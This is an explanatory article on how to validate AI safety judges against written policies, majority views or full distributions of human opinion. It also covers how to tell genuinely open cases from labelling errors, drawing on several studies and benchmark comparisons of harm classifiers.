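Measures that compare single labels, such as kappa, did worse than the response-set measure even when β was small. The best forced-choice measure was a version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It did almost as well as the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. A team that already has forced-choice labels can recover much of the lost information by collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to select judges almost as good as those selected with full response sets.

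These results show that the choice of measure can matter a lot, but they don't show how much it matters for harm. The researchers assumed people's response sets rather than observing them. They also kept β the same for every item within a task, whereas a harm dataset probably contains many clear cases and a smaller group of open ones. They scored both practical tasks by response sets, which favours a measure built from response sets. A company whose rule is to block whatever most people call harmful in a forced choice could reasonably prefer a different judge. The models are now old, and newer ones may handle open cases differently.

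### What should the judge reproduce?

Whether a judge's answer to an open case is an error depends on what the team wants the judge to reproduce. In the set of 100, suppose that 60% of some population would call each of the 20 open outputs harmful. The table scores three judges against a written policy, against that population's majority view and against the full distribution of its views:

| Judge's answer to each open output | Written policy | Majority view | Distribution of views |
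|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | no errors | 20 errors | 60 points too low on each |
| Harmful | no errors | no errors | 40 points too high on each |
| 60% probability of harm, so it flags | no errors | no errors | no error |

The case for using a written policy as the target is that people can inspect, criticise and change it. Developers and customers can find out in advance what a judge should flag, and a new group of labellers doesn't change the standard without anyone noticing. Berlin and Swanda also show that a detailed policy can settle many cases. They had six models label 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations for each category of harm, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with a full constitution. With the paragraph, the other models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, after weighting for the normal mix of traffic. With the constitution,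 GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each disagreed with Opus on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and the largest reduction in disagreement was 57-fold.

Most of these conversations were harmless, so even 3 disagreements per 1,000 could be a sizeable share of the harmful ones. Disagreement for the smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, was about ten times as high as for the larger GPT-5.4 models, so not every model could apply such long rules. Even when models agree, they may share a misreading.

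Validating a judge against a policy requires people who know the policy well enough to say which labels it permits for each output. They should record both labels where the policy permits both, and the judge errs only if it gives a label that the policy rules out. The policy must be the one the judge was meant to apply. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three safety judges on the same responses to harmful questions. Overall, the judges flagged similar shares, from 14% to 20%. But on fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8%, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma only 0.2%, while ShieldGemma flagged more responses about chemical weapons than either of the others.

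The likely reason is that none of ShieldGemma's four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material) is about fraud. If so, it may have applied its own policies correctly to nearly every response about fraud, but it would still be a poor choice for a company that wants to detect fraud. Its kappas of 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two judges don't show whether it applied the right policy incorrectly or a different policy correctly.

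A majority view is a better target when the harm depends largely on how people react to an answer. If most members of a religious group find a joke about their faith degrading, a policy expert's opinion that it is acceptable may not matter. Using the majority view also gives the people affected a say, which they lack when a company writes the rules alone. The team has to name the population, draw raters from it at random and report who they were. "Judge error" then means differing from that population's majority, even if the judge's answer is defensible.

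This target requires many raters when opinion is closely divided. If 60% of a population considers an output harmful, three random raters will produce a "harmless" majority 35% of the time. With 25 raters this still happens about 15% of the time, and with 123, the number in DICES, about 1%. Most validations have two or three labellers, so on divided cases their majority label is weak evidence of what most of the population thinks.

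Even a precise majority label omits the minority's view. Oesterling and colleagues compared simple rules fitted to each demographic group's labels with rules fitted to the majority label of all raters. Most groups had their own rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the majority called safe. A classifier trained only on majority labels would not learn that these groups saw harm in those conversations. The researchers don't claim that belonging to a group causes a particular view of safety. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because the study made many comparisons using 350 conversations.

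The main argument for making the full distribution of views the target is that, when there is no single right answer, disagreement shows who considers what harmful, and a single label discards that information. Oesterling and colleagues cite several earlier studies that modelled annotators individually and reported better performance and better representation of different views. Someone who uses a distribution can also choose a threshold later. A children's service might block anything that at least 10% of parents consider harmful, while a research tool might block only what at least 70% of its users consider harmful.

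Validating a judge against the distribution of human opinion requires many raters for each output and a judge that reports a probability or a range of views. The judge's error is the difference between the share of people it predicts will call an output harmful and the share of the population who would. If 60% of people would call an output harmful, the 95% interval for an estimate from five raters is about ±43 percentage points, and with 123 raters it is about ±9. Asking one judge the same question repeatedly isn't enough to estimate this share, because the variation in its answers reflects its own inconsistency, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

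A distribution of labels also has to lead to a decision. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that an output counts as unsafe if any group's rule applies. This lets every group flag an output, but the false alarms of all the groups accumulate, as they do under the "any" rule for several labellers. Because the added rules can only give more reasons to call an output unsafe, the proposal doesn't represent people who think the majority is too cautious.

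### Is indeterminacy an excuse for bad labelling?

An output has no single right label only if the policy permits both labels, and disagreement alone doesn't establish this. Otherwise a team with careless labellers could describe every disagreement as a difference of perspective, and a developer could call each of its judge's mistakes a borderline case. The DICES raters who judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's answer had misunderstood their task. Berlin and Swanda's annotators who didn't flag a request for a pirated film may have had a sincere view about piracy, but the constitution explicitly covered it. Their labels were wrong if the target is the written policy, though they may be useful evidence if the target is the population's view of harm.

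Reviewers should decide which outputs are open before anyone sees the judge's verdicts, and they should include outputs on which the labellers agreed. If they look for open cases only among the outputs on which the judge and the labels disagree, they repeat the flaw of discrepant analysis, and the judge's score can't fall. They should treat an output as open only after writing down how the policy supports each label.

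A team can reasonably exclude open outputs from the score as long as it reports how many there were. For the set of 100, it could report that the judge made no errors on the 80 clear outputs and that the harm rate was 30% to 50%. If it reported only the lack of errors, readers might assume that the judge had settled every case.

### Telling open cases from errors

The most direct test is to ask raters for their reasons. A rater who says "the user's question was racist" has probably rated the wrong text, while one who says "changing the subject leaves the claim unchallenged" has pointed to a gap in the policy. Oesterling and colleagues are sceptical, because explanations add a lot of work and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Inaccurate explanations matter less if the team only wants to know whether the policy could support the label. The team can also reduce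 the work by asking about only a sample of labels.

Their own method infers each rater's reasons from the labels. To check it, they took texts that AI labellers had called unsafe, edited out the features that the inferred rules treated as unsafe, and had the AI models label the texts again. The rules correctly predicted most of the new labels, although some edits only added a disclaimer. A team could run a similar test with people by showing them the same chatbot answer after a harmless question. If a rater then changes the label to safe, the user's original message was probably the reason for the unsafe label, provided the answer means the same after both messages.

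Letting raters mark several labels takes less work than asking for reasons, though Guerdan and colleagues expect it to demand more thought than a forced choice. If one rater accepts only "harmful" and another accepts both labels but chose "harmless" when allowed only one, their views overlap, and the forced choice may have caused the disagreement. If one accepts only "harmful" and the other only "harmless", either at least one of them has made a mistake or they read the policy or weighed the harms differently. Raters might also mark both labels to avoid thinking, so the team should include some outputs with obvious answers to catch this.

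Where possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a simpler design, with a third option such as "maybe" and an instruction to use it whenever both other options are reasonable. It is essential to define the third option this way. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), GPT-4o sorted 60,000 model responses in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, and labelled 12.4% of them ambiguous. For one fairly weak model, Qwen1.5-7B, the share was nearly 30%. Some of those responses may have been labelled ambiguous because they were badly written, not because the policy permitted two labels.

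People labelled 3,000 of the responses with the same four options, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.64. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave partial credit for near misses, such as one choosing "ambiguous" and the other "unsafe", kappa rose to 0.67. They infer that many of the disagreements were borderline cases. The rise is small, and their scale also placed "refusal" next to "safe", so confusing those two earned partial credit. The list of which labels people and GPT-4o confused would be better evidence than the overall kappa.

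A third approach is to clarify the policy and see whether disagreement falls. Sometimes a case has no single right answer only because one label covers two questions. Berlin and Swanda give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a colleague. If the chatbot refuses, a single label for the whole conversation might defensibly be either "harmful" or "not harmful". Their constitutions have separate labels for intent and content, so labellers can record harmful intent without harmful content.

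Clearer policy text can reduce disagreement by helping raters who had misread an existing rule, so a drop in disagreement doesn't prove that the earlier labels were all defensible. The team can check whether the new ruling could have been derived from the old policy. It should also randomly assign half the raters to the old version and half to the new one, because a single group that labels the same outputs twice may improve through practice alone.

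No single test separates all the causes, but together they leave different patterns:

| Cause of disagreement | Same rater looks again carefully | Rater may mark both labels | Policy now settles the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually changes the label | usually marks one | little change |
| Misunderstood task | keeps the label | usually marks one | falls only if the new text corrects the misunderstanding |
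| Gap in the policy | may choose either label | often marks both | falls |
| Different weighing of harms | usually keeps the label | marks one or both | falls if raters follow a rule they dislike |

The last row is the hardest to confirm. Raters who keep their labels after a clear ruling may disagree with the rule or may have misunderstood it, and their labels would be the same in either case. A short quiz on what the policy requires, not on whether the rater agrees with it, would help tell the two groups apart. Raters who answer the quiz correctly but still label by their own standard are giving an opinion about the policy. The team should exclude their labels when measuring how well a judge applies the rules, and keep them when measuring what people consider harmful.
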